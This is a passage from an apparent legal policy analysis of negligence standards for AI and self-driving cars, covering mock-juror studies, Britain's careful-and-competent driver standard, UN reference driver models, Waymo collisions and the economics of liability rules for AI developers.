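Earlier experiments suggested that laypeople ignore efficiency. In *The Empirical Reasonable Person*, Jaeger (2021) gave mock jurors negligence cases and varied whether the missing precaution was worth its cost and how many other people would have taken it. Their verdicts depended on what others would have done and never on the cost comparison. But his jury instructions defined negligence as a lack of "ordinary care", which may have steered jurors towards common practice. When he tried the materials on a small class of law and economics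 students, nearly all of them judged negligence by whether the precaution was worth its cost.

Jaeger studied the question again in 2025, leaving out custom. Across five experiments, 1,046 Americans each read one short case and rated from 1 to 8 how far they agreed that the defendant was negligent. In one case, a farmer chose a cheaper farming method that could set off a landslide, and a landslide destroyed his neighbour's barn. Depending on the version, the safer method would have cost him $6 or $100,000 more, the chance of a landslide was 0.2% or 20%, and the barn was worth $4,000 or $400,000.

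Jaeger chose these figures so that the cost of safety alone would determine negligence under the Hand formula. The expected loss was always between $8 and $80,000, so Dylan was negligent whenever safety cost $6 and never when it cost $100,000. The chance of a landslide therefore should not have affected the ratings of anyone applying the formula. Yet across both costs, the average rating was 5.6 when the chance was 20% and 4.7 when it was 0.2%. Cost also affected the ratings, which averaged 5.9 when safety cost $6 and 4.3 when it cost $100,000. The value of the barn made no difference.

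The table gives each effect size as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that one factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. By convention, 0.01 is a small effect, 0.06 a medium one and 0.14 a large one.

| Case | Cost of the precaution | Probability of harm | Severity of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer, landslide | 0.145 | 0.058 | not significant |
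| Man who owns a cricket field, stray ball | 0.064 | 0.022 | 0.053 |
| Company that owns a cricket field, stray ball | not significant | 0.048 | not significant |
| Farmer, with cost and probability varied by the same ratio | 0.034 | 0.099 | not tested separately |
| Farmer, with the cost comparison worked out for participants | 0.102 | 0.056 | not tested separately |

Probability was the only factor that mattered in all five experiments, though cost had a larger measured effect in three of them. The figures support Jaeger's claim that people give probability more weight than the formula allows, but they don't show that probability outweighs cost.

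Participants might have used probability as a shortcut because they found the arithmetic too hard. To check, Jaeger told one group which method a cost-benefit analysis favoured. Some of them read that the safer method would have cost $9,000 and prevented a 60% chance of losing a $10,000 barn, so the analysis favoured the cheaper method. They still gave Dylan an average rating above 5.8.

Jaeger takes this as support for the Kantian view of reasonableness, in which the risk matters more than the cost of avoiding it. He also offers a less principled explanation, that mock jurors may dislike probable harms in the way people dislike probable losses. Most people prefer a 45% chance of losing $6,000 to a 90% chance of losing $3,000, although the expected loss is the same. The effect of cost is also uncertain, because the cheap precautions cost between $4 and $90, and people may condemn anyone who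 omits a trivial precaution without comparing its cost with anything.

### What this means for a company on trial

Nearly every defendant in an AI case will be a company, so the comparison between the two cricket cases is the most relevant. In both, a ball flew into a park and hit someone because there was no safety net. When a man owned the field, people judged him less harshly if a net would have been expensive. When a company owned it, the price had no significant effect. Jaeger warns that this could be chance, and a significant result in one experiment but not in another doesn't prove that the two differ. But earlier research also found that people hold companies to a higher standard than individuals. If jurors disregard a company's costs, a chatbot developer would gain little from proving that a safety filter was too expensive.

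When a product has many users, the same risk can also be described either as a small chance of injury for each user or as a number of people injured. Jaeger imagines a product with 100,000 users and a design choice that raises each user's risk of injury by 0.1% a year. The company's lawyer would describe this as one chance in a thousand, and the claimant's lawyer as 100 more injured people every year. With a chatbot that millions of people use, even a very small risk per user makes some injuries almost certain. Jaeger has not tested which description persuades jurors, but his results suggest that the choice could matter, even though the expected loss used in the Hand formula is the same either way.

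Cost, probability and severity together never explained more than 21% of the variation in ratings. When the net cost $14,400 and would have prevented only a 1% chance of a $600 injury, 69% of participants still found the field's owner negligent. Something else evidently influenced them, possibly the fact that every defendant in these cases knew about the risk. Jaeger cites research showing that mock jurors are more likely to blame a defendant who knew a risk was high, although the objective standard is supposed to disregard what the defendant was thinking. This supports Ramakrishnan's worry about testing, since a developer that measures how often its model gives dangerous advice can no longer say it was unaware of the risk.

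Mock jurors read a page or so of undisputed facts and answer alone, while real jurors hear days of conflicting evidence and deliberate. Jaeger points out that juries usually reach the verdict most of their members favored at the start, and that mock jurors tend to reach similar verdicts whether they read a case or watch it on video. A bigger limitation for AI cases is that he left out deaths, because people resist putting a price on a life. Suits such as the Raines' are about deaths, and the severity of the harm may affect judgments much more in them than it did in his cases of property damage and bruises.

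Real jurors also know the outcome of the conduct they are judging. Tobia and colleagues describe a 1996 study in which people judged how therapists had handled a possibly dangerous patient. Among participants told that the patient later became violent, 24% called the therapist negligent, compared with 6% of those told he did not and 9% of those not told the outcome. Jurors in an AI negligence case will always be in the first group's position, because nobody can sue in negligence until harm has occurred.

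Tobia (2026), in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, asks what idea of the reasonable would remain if courts could remove such biases. He argues that the evidence counts against both an intuitive cost-benefit test and a demanding moral one, and favours a standard in between. This only partly fits the results on cost, because Jaeger's participants responded to cost in four of the five experiments, though less consistently than to probability.

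### Building a reasonable version of the defendant

Judges often ask jurors to imagine a reasonable person in the defendant's situation, which leaves open how much that person should resemble the defendant. For *How to make a reasonable person*, Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg wrote eleven cases, each with fifteen facts about the defendant. One concerned Nadia, a software engineer with red hair who shot her abusive husband as he attacked her. In the first experiment, 150 Americans rated how normal each fact was, how much control the defendant had over it and how relevant it was to the outcome. Another 200 took part in a second experiment. Some chose the facts that would also be true of a reasonable person, and others chose the facts that would not.

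In effect, participants started with the defendant and changed the unusual choices. They kept 59% of the facts and rejected 6%, and 95% of the rejected facts were things the defendant had done. Each extra point for normality on a seven-point scale multiplied the odds of keeping a fact by 3.7, and each extra point for control multiplied the odds of rejecting it by 3.2.

Respondents were less sure which personal traits the law should take into account. When asked whether jurors should picture, say, a reasonable woman or a reasonable timid person, many answered near one end of the scale or the other. Support for a plain "reasonable person" was broader and averaged 68 out of 100.

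All the defendants were human, and it is hard to say what people would keep if the defendant were a machine. A juror who started with a self-driving car and changed only its unusual choices would keep its sensors and quick reactions, and would arrive at something like Abbott's reasonable computer. A juror who found it more natural to picture a person at the wheel would apply the human standard instead. A judge could settle this with a one-sentence instruction, but without it two jurors might apply different standards without noticing.

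### Blaming the car

Experiments on how people judge machines have mostly measured blame. The best-known early one is *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020). Participants read about cars that killed a pedestrian while a person and a machine shared the driving. When only one of them made a mistake, participants put more blame on the one that made it, but when both did, they blamed the machine less than the person. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would therefore be too lenient with faulty systems, and suggested that legislation should set the safety standards for such cars.

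The verdict in *Benavides v. Tesla* also supports this, since the jury put most of the responsibility on the driver. The support is weak, because the driver had plainly been careless and the jury still awarded punitive damages against Tesla.

People seem to judge a car more harshly when it drives alone. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Franklin, Awad and Lagnado compared automated cars with human drivers who made mistakes in the same situations. How difficult the situation was affected how much people blamed both, but they blamed the automated car more throughout. This is consistent with the earlier result on shared driving, since people may turn to blaming the machine only when there is no human driver to blame.

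De Freitas, Zhou and colleagues went further in *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (2025) by asking about crashes in which the automated car was not at fault. Participants were more inclined to imagine how the car might have avoided the crash than how an equally blameless human driver might have. They also held the car's maker more liable than the human driver. Suppose someone runs a red light and hits a robotaxi. Under the human standard, the robotaxi's maker is not liable if an attentive driver could not have avoided the crash. A juror who asks only whether the car could have done something will often find that it could, because its sensors cover every side at all times. In practice this comes close to comparing the car with a perfect driver, even if the juror would never say that cars must be perfect.

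Blame is a poor substitute for a finding of negligence, because a person can blame a company for putting driverless cars on the road at all and still accept that this car drove as well as anyone could have. In mock-juror studies of doctors who use AI, participants do consider what a reasonable physician would have done, but the defendant is the doctor. Few experiments have people judge directly whether the machine itself acted reasonably. A useful one would give participants the same crash and jury instructions, change only whether a person or a computer was driving, and let them deliberate before they answered.

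## Turning a standard into a measurement: the case of driving

A jury deciding whether a self-driving car should have avoided a crash can usually rely only on its own idea of a good driver. Legislators and engineers have tried to replace that idea with something they can test. Britain's Parliament has written the standard of a careful and competent driver into a statute, and engineers have built reference driver models, which are mathematical models of how a human driver reacts to danger. Engineers can run a model driver and an automated car through the same simulated emergency and see which of them crashes.

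### Why Britain chose "careful and competent"

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary can authorise a vehicle to drive itself if it can do so safely and legally. The Act requires the transport secretary to publish a statement of safety principles to guide that decision. The principles should aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads are safer with them than without them.

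The statement does not decide who pays after a crash. Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of a car that was driving itself compensates the victim even if the car drove well. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, had consulted on three standards. An automated car could be required to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through her own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who replied wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The Commissions concluded that the choice was a political one for ministers.

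Like Koopman, ministers rejected the average driver as the standard because the average includes impaired and distracted people. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024) reports on a 2022 consultation in which 56% of 66 responses favoured the competent and careful driver standard and 39% did not, though none of the opponents thought it too strict.

The department also decided against a higher standard, such as that of an expert driver. It thinks this would delay cars that could already prevent injuries, and it objects that nobody has defined driving that is better than careful and competent. When it asked people what such driving would involve, many of the behaviours they listed were ones that others had given as signs of careful and competent driving. The second objection is less persuasive, because the department's consultations produced no clear definition of careful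 and competent driving either.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more definite test for automated lane-keeping systems, in which a "careful and competent" driver is someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This is close to an expert standard, although it keeps the term "careful and competent".

### Ten draft principles

On 17 June 2026 the Department for Transport published a draft of the statement. It sets the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers and contains ten principles, under which self-driving vehicles should:

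1. obey traffic laws and the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to road use
2. keep control of the vehicle at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively
4. adapt to road and weather conditions
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
8. interact safely with the emergency services
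9. drive themselves only within the limits of their design
10. take account of the territory where they operate.

The notes on the tenth principle come closest to defining the benchmark driver. Under these notes, any comparison with human drivers should use British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, in comparable places and circumstances. Under the sixth principle, vehicles should avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group, which would stop a company from making its passengers safer at the expense of pedestrians.

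The department considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it. Britain has no large driverless fleets yet, so companies could not collect enough data before authorisation. Risk also varies with the type of road, and some police forces' crash records are unreliable. The trade association techUK thinks comparisons with ordinary crash statistics will be largely ineffective until automated vehicles are as widespread as human-driven ones.

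These are good reasons not to rely on crash rates at the start, but the principles leave a lot to the examiner's judgment. For example, a car must respond to hazards in time, but no principle specifies how quickly. The principles are still a draft. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026 and, subject to its outcome, the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

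### What the public expected

The Department for Transport also commissioned *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), which describes six workshops on the standard with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, held separately for drivers and non-drivers. Many participants found "careful and competent" vague, but accepted it once they understood that it meant better than the average driver. A graph of driving quality helped persuade them. Their support therefore depended partly on an explanation that a juror or a passenger may never hear.

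Participants disagreed about how many people already meet the standard. Most of the drivers in the study thought the majority of British drivers do, while none of the non-drivers in Leicester thought so. One person wanted automated cars to be better than the top 5% of drivers, and another suggested using the advanced driving test. When the researchers described crashes, participants often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. This is a much stricter standard than the one the department has in mind, because the department concedes that some collisions will still happen.

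They described good driving as behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and being considerate, and rarely mentioned casualty statistics. This supports the form of the draft principles. But they also wanted real-world safety data and certification by an independent body, and they distrusted information directly from manufacturers.

Meeting the standard may not be enough to attract passengers. *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, by DG Cities, one of the firms that ran the workshops, reports a survey in which 36.8% of people were willing to use an automated vehicle as safe as a competent and careful driver. The share rose to 56.5% for a slightly safer vehicle, and reached three quarters only for a much safer one.

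### A careful driver in numbers

Britain wants its standard to match international rules. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, whose vehicle regulations also apply in many countries outside Europe, has drafted a general regulation on automated driving systems. Under the draft, an automated system would have to be at least as safe as a careful, competent human driver. Manufacturers would have to run a safety management system, monitor their vehicles in use and present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. In June 2026 the Department for Transport expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopted it.

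UN Regulation 157, an older and narrower rule, describes the driver in numbers. It covers automated lane-keeping on motorways and includes two reference driver models for three situations. In a cut-in, another car moves into the lane just ahead. In a cut-out, the car in front changes lane and reveals a slower or stationary one. In the third situation, the car in front brakes. Mattas and colleagues (2022) explain in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* that the models distinguish preventable situations from unpreventable ones, and that regulators expect an automated car to avoid a crash in the preventable ones.

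*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) describes how both models simulate a driver's response when another car cuts in. In the "competent and careful" model, the driver starts to perceive danger when the other car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, a total of 1.15 seconds, and brakes only if the two cars would otherwise collide within 2 seconds. The braking takes 0.6 seconds to reach 7.6 metres per second squared, the deceleration of an emergency stop.

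The other UN model, called the fuzzy safety model, predicts where both cars are going and brakes in proportion to the threat instead of using a single threshold for danger. It brakes gently at first, at up to 4 metres per second squared, and at up to 6 when a crash is imminent, but like the first model it cannot steer.

Waymo built its own benchmark, NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired road user with eyes on the conflict. This imaginary driver is never drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone. Its reaction time depends on how quickly the evidence of danger builds up, so it responds faster to a car that swerves across its path than to one that drifts. In 2022 Waymo tested this model and its own software on reconstructions of fatal crashes, putting each in place of a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The modelled human avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided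 75%. Even a driver who always pays attention would therefore have crashed in more than a third of these cases, which the workshop participants might not have expected.

These models mainly test whether a driver avoids a crash at the last moment. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) think testing focuses too much on collisions. Their paper, *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, proposes a framework that would also assess how well a car drives in general.

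### A child steps into the road

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 mph, or 17.9 metres per second, when a child steps out 150 feet ahead. The distance the car needs to stop is

d = v × t + v² / (2a),

where v is its speed, t is the time before it starts to brake and a is its braking rate, here 7 metres per second squared.

| Driver | Reaction time | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Total | Result |
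|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower human driver | 1.5 s | 88 ft | 75 ft | 163 ft | Hits the child at about 17 mph |
| Human driver with the UN reaction time | 1.15 s | 67 ft | 75 ft | 142 ft | Stops 8 ft short |
| Machine | 0.3 s | 18 ft | 75 ft | 93 ft | Stops 57 ft short |

Suppose an automated car has a software fault, takes 1.4 seconds to react and hits the child at about 12 mph. If the standard is the slower driver, the car did nothing wrong, because he would have hit her harder. If the standard is the driver who takes 1.15 seconds, or another machine, the car is at fault. The choice between the two human drivers matters only when the child steps out between 142 and 163 feet away, because both would hit her if she were closer and both would stop if she were further away.

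Assumptions about braking can also reverse the result. The table assumes that the brakes work at full force immediately. The UN model assumes harder braking that takes 0.6 seconds to build up. If the driver with the UN reaction time also brakes this way, she needs about 154 feet to stop and hits the child after all. The regulation applies its model only to other vehicles on motorways, but a court that used the model's reaction time in a case like this would have to decide whether to use its braking assumptions too.

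At 30 mph, even the driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs only 108 feet to stop. Slowing down by 10 mph saves him nearly as much distance as reacting a second faster, and a careful driver who sees children on the pavement may already have slowed down.

### How much room a careful driver leaves

A reference driver model starts when danger appears. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, also covers what a driver should do beforehand. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driving technology, published it in 2017. Its best-known rule gives the minimum distance between a car and the one in front:

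d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f. The rear car's response time is ρ, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

The formula assumes a bad case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car speeds up until it responds, then brakes only as hard as the rule requires. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while it stops.

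Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second, about 45 mph. If the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 3, b is 4 and B is 8 metres per second squared, the rear car must stay 43 metres behind. If it can be relied on to brake at 6 instead of 4, the distance falls to 24 metres. Physics determines the distance once the values are set, but whoever chooses the values is in effect setting the standard of care, much as a jury does when it decides how closely a careful driver would follow.

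Under RSS, once the values are fixed, a car that keeps its distance and responds as the rules require is not responsible for a crash. RSS also requires cars to be careful where something blocks their view, which a model of reaction times alone would not cover.

### Are the model drivers careful?

Olleja and colleagues checked both UN models against real drivers. They used 38 near-crashes from an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers on ordinary journeys for up to three years. In each one, another car had cut in and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the event on a computer, removed the volunteer's braking and let each model drive instead. Without braking, the cars collided in 24 of the 38 events.

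The competent and careful model did worse than the volunteers. It responded in 34 events and braked later than the human driver in 27 of them. The median delay across all 34 was half a second. It crashed in three events, all of which involved another car moving sideways quickly, because the model takes the same time to react whether a car swerves or drifts. Olleja and colleagues conclude that it does not behave like a competent and careful driver.

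The fuzzy safety model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human driver in 28 of the 38 events, and more than two seconds earlier in five of them. In one event it braked for a car that was still two lanes away. A real driver who braked this early would annoy the people behind her and might cause a different crash.

A regulator who used the competent and careful model would excuse some crashes that ordinary attentive people avoid. The fuzzy safety model could lead to the opposite mistake. It might slow down when another car wobbles harmlessly, and so avoid a crash when that car suddenly cuts in. The regulator would then call the crash preventable even though a careful person could not have prevented it.

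The comparison slightly favors the volunteers, however. Every event was a near-crash, so by definition the volunteers avoided a collision every time. The sample did not include events in which an equally careful driver had crashed, or those in which the driver had steered out of trouble. The researchers say that future tests should include crashes. Still, the selection does not explain why a model of a careful driver usually braked half a second later than volunteers on ordinary drives.

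### The collision in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road from behind a large SUV. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

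Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting a pedestrian. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The statement doesn't give the reaction time or braking rate used in the model. If both the car and the modelled driver brake at 7 metres per second squared, the car's lower impact speed comes from starting to brake about 0.3 seconds earlier. A modelled driver who reacted 0.3 seconds faster would therefore have done as well as the car, so Waymo's claim depends on a small difference in the assumed reaction time.

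The comparison also treats the car's speed as given. The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but the car was about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone, a distance it would cover in less than two seconds. Braking at a fixed rate over a fixed distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, whatever the starting speed. Here that amount was at least 17² − 6², or 253. Since 15² is 225, the same car at 15 mph would have stopped before it reached her, assuming she appeared at the same distance and the car reacted and braked the same way.

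A person driving at 15 mph would probably still have hit the girl harder than the Waymo did, because people react more slowly. But at 12 mph, the modelled driver would very probably have stopped in time. To decide whether the Waymo drove worse than a careful human, a court would therefore have to decide how fast a careful person drives past a school at drop-off time, which can't be determined from a model of reaction times.

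Regulators are asking the same question. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car was appropriately cautious given that it was near a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles around. NHTSA is also checking whether Waymo's cars obey speed limits in and around school zones. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB has published a conclusion, so Waymo's figures remain the company's own account of how its car compares with a person.

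### Waymo's crash rates

One collision cannot show how safe a fleet is, and Waymo's overall record is good. The Department for Transport cites a Waymo study of 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. The study found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. It compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates, which is much fairer than using a national average.

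A separate study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re counted insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with people driving recent models, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer safety equipment explains little of the difference.

Both studies compare Waymo with ordinary drivers, not with careful and competent ones. But for serious injuries, the gap is so large that the choice of standard may not matter. If Waymo's rate is 15% of the human average, it would be 70% lower than the rate for sober, attentive drivers even if they had only half as many serious crashes per mile as the average driver.

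The figures are less conclusive about deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would cause fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles, so the study cannot show whether Waymo causes fewer. The studies also cover only one company's cars in a few American cities, running software that Waymo has since changed. As the department points out, their results may not apply to other companies or to Britain.

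Crash rates also leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, illegally passed a school bus that had stopped to pick up children, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Waymo had already issued a recall over this problem in December 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations. Passing a stopped bus would count against a fleet under a rule like the first of Britain's draft principles, however few crashes the fleet had.

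### Advice has no stopping distance

Parts of this approach would work for chatbots. Britain's ninth principle, about staying within design limits, would suit a medical chatbot almost unchanged. A court or regulator could also build a reference nurse. Suppose twenty triage nurses read a chatbot's conversation with a man who has an embolism, one message at a time, and each marks when she would send him to hospital. If eighteen would send him by his sixth message and the chatbot has not done so by his thirtieth, the chatbot is far slower than a competent nurse.

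The reference nurse would need the kind of check that Olleja and colleagues gave the UN models. Nurses who know they are in a study may be more suspicious than they are on a busy night shift, and a panel that sends everyone to hospital is too cautious, like the model that brakes for cars two lanes away. Researchers could compare the panel's answers with those nurses gave in recorded calls to a telephone line, including calls about harmless symptoms.

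Linking a late warning to an injury is much harder. In a crash, speed, reaction time and braking determine how hard the car hits the child. Twenty-four messages might take ten minutes or, in a case like Scott Winters's, weeks. The man might also ignore the warning, or reach hospital too late to benefit. A medical expert could estimate how much the delay mattered, but could not calculate it from the conversation. For other advice, such as whether to settle a lawsuit, competent advisers may disagree about the right answer.

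A conversation is also harder to replay than a drive. In the simulations by Olleja and colleagues, the other car follows its recorded path whatever the model driver does. That is a tolerable simplification for a few seconds on a motorway, but the man's next message depends on the last answer he received. If a nurse had asked about his breathing at the start, he might have mentioned the pain in his chest an hour earlier. A panel that reads the recorded conversation treats the chatbot's earlier answers as fixed, just as Waymo's comparison treats the car's speed as fixed. For a fairer test, the nurses would have to question an actor who knows the man's symptoms and starts from his first message.

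## What each standard makes a developer pay for

A developer that knows which standard a court will apply can work out how much is worth spending on safety. Economists who study law compare liability rules by assuming that a firm minimizes its own costs and asking what each rule would lead it to do.

Suppose a firm can spend nothing, $2 million, $4 million or $9 million a year on the safety of an AI system that might injure strangers. People doing the same task would cause $5 million of harm a year. Figures in the tables below are in millions of dollars a year.

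| Safety spending | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 |

The total of spending and harm is lowest when the firm spends $4 million. Raising spending from $2 million to $4 million prevents $3 million of harm, but raising it from $4 million to $9 million prevents only another $1 million.

### The same firm under each rule

We assume that courts get the facts right and that a firm that falls below the standard pays for all the harm it causes. With no liability and no worry about its reputation, the firm would spend nothing to prevent harm.

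If the standard is the human rate of harm, the firm can avoid liability by spending $2 million to reduce its harm to the human level of 5. It won't spend another $2 million, because that would benefit only strangers.

A court applies Koopman and Widen's human standard to single acts, so the firm pays for each accident that a careful person would have avoided, however good its average. It will go from 2 to 4 if doing so saves it more than $2 million in damages. The move prevents $3 million of harm in all, so the firm will make it only if more than two thirds of that harm would have come from mistakes a careful person would not make. That is likely if the system runs red lights, but not if no human driver could have avoided its remaining accidents.

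Under a professional standard based on custom, the firm spends whatever the industry spends. If its competitors spend $2 million, so does it, and if they spend nothing, it can do the same. But if the custom is to spend $9 million, the firm would save money by not following it, because spending $4 million and paying for the remaining harm would cost only $6 million in total. The same is true under a reasonable-machine standard set by the safest system. An excessive standard therefore works much like strict liability, unless juries add punitive damages. This limits the harm that jurors can do by ignoring the cost of precautions.

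Under the risk-utility test, a design that costs $2 million is defective, because a feasible alternative costs $2 million more and prevents $3 million of harm. The firm therefore spends $4 million on the safer design. Even if a court made it pay only for the harm that the safer design would have prevented, keeping the original design would cost it $5 million in total. The Hand formula gives the same answer.

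Under strict liability, the firm pays for all the harm, so its costs are the totals in the table above. The firm also chooses 4, and then pays its victims $2 million.

| Rule | Firm spends on safety | Firm pays victims | Victims bear | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Human rate of harm | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Custom, if the industry spends 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Safest machine, if a rival spends 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
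| Risk-utility test | 4 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strict liability | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

The risk-utility test gives this result only if somebody can prove in court that the $4 million design was feasible. If only the firm's engineers know about it, the firm can stay at 2. Strict liability gives the same result even if only the engineers know.

Strict liability also rewards research that no court would have required. Suppose $1 million of research would cut the remaining harm from $2 million to $0.5 million. A firm that already passes the risk-utility test gains nothing from this research, and may discover a new precaution that courts will then expect it to take. Under strict liability, the firm saves $1.5 million in damages.

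### The harm that remains after reasonable care

A firm that passes the risk-utility test leaves its victims to bear $2 million of harm a year. This also affects how much of the risky activity the firm carries on, known as its activity level. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, the law professor who defended Rhode Island's bill, gives the example of a man who runs someone over with his SUV. A court will ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, examining how a developer tested its model but not whether it should have built or released the model at all.

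Suppose the firm is considering a second market, where it would earn $1 million after paying for the same precautions and cause another $2 million of harm. Under negligence it enters, because it doesn't have to pay for the harm. Under strict liability it stays out, because paying for the harm would leave it with a $1 million loss.

But profit may be only part of the benefit. If people in the new market would gain $3 million more than they pay, entering would be worth $2 million to society (1 + 3 − 2), and strict liability would prevent it. Ramakrishnan's main objection is that under strict liability a developer pays for all the harm it causes but earns only part of the benefit. He thinks general-purpose models are especially likely to benefit people who don't pay for them.

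*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes grants, tax credits and prizes for the kinds of AI development that help others. Ramakrishnan replies that subsidies would have to be extremely specific. Suppose a developer is deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer to harm himself, it will make the model refuse too often. A general grant won't change this, because the developer receives it whether the model answers or not. This is a good argument against strict liability for ordinary information, but it is weaker when the model does something that benefits hardly anyone except its owner.

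### When careful people escape liability and machines do not

Abbott objects that strict liability can lead firms to keep human workers who are more dangerous than machines. Suppose a company can spend $10 million a year on workers who cause $5 million of harm, or the same amount on a machine, including its safety measures, that causes $2 million of harm. The machine is better for society because its total cost is $12 million instead of $15 million. But if courts would find the workers careless only in accidents that account for $1 million of the harm, the company pays $11 million if it uses people and $12 million if it uses the machine, because strict liability makes it pay for all the harm the machine causes. It therefore keeps the people, and the public suffers an extra $3 million of harm every year.

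Judging the machine by negligence would remove the problem, because the machine would then cost a careful company only 10. Making the company strictly liable for its human workers would also work, because the workers would then cost it 15 and the machine 12. This second change would compensate more victims, but it would alter the law far more than Abbott's proposal.

In this example, the objection fails if courts blame the workers for more than $2 million of the harm, or if the machine is more than $1 million a year cheaper to run. Both conditions seem likely in driving. Courts treat even a good driver's brief lapse as negligence. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, cites an estimate that driver error causes 94% of accidents, though he notes that bad roads and weather may contribute to some of them. The objection is stronger in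 medicine, where many patients are harmed even though their doctors did nothing wrong.

### Treating AI like dynamite

Product liability is strict only for some defects. Weil proposes a broader rule based on the law of abnormally dangerous activities. Someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries that result, even if they took every reasonable precaution. The rule covers uncommon activities that create large risks even when done carefully. Weil argues that courts should apply it to the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands. A developer would then be liable for foreseeable harm that arises from what makes the activity dangerous, but not for unrelated accidents such as a delivery van crash.

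Weil objects to negligence, as he did in his testimony on Rhode Island's bill, because established precautions may not be enough. If someone bypasses a fully tested model's safeguards and uses it to run an enormous scam, the developer would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Weil thinks that waiting until safety techniques improve may sometimes be the responsible choice, and that a developer is more likely to wait if it has to pay for the harm.

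A legislature could adopt such a rule directly. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, has drafted a model bill that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable. The bill would cancel contracts that force others to cover a developer's liability and ban compulsory arbitration and liability waivers. People would have six years to sue after discovering an injury, and could still bring claims in negligence and product liability.

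Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could, on their own, extend strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to AI developers. They have generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, so gun makers are not strictly liable for shootings. Under the Restatement (Third), an activity in common usage can't be abnormally dangerous. Only a few companies now build the most powerful models, but he expects many more to do so, which would make the activity harder to call uncommon.

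He also sees no clear way to decide which abilities are abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid by itself presumably qualifies, but it is less clear whether a model qualifies if it finds flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code. These abilities differ mainly in how much risk they create, which a court would weigh anyway in a negligence case. The lack of a clear line is a serious problem for judges but a smaller one for legislators, who can choose a threshold. California and New York already require developers to disclose how they guard against the misuse of models that could carry out attacks like one on a power grid.

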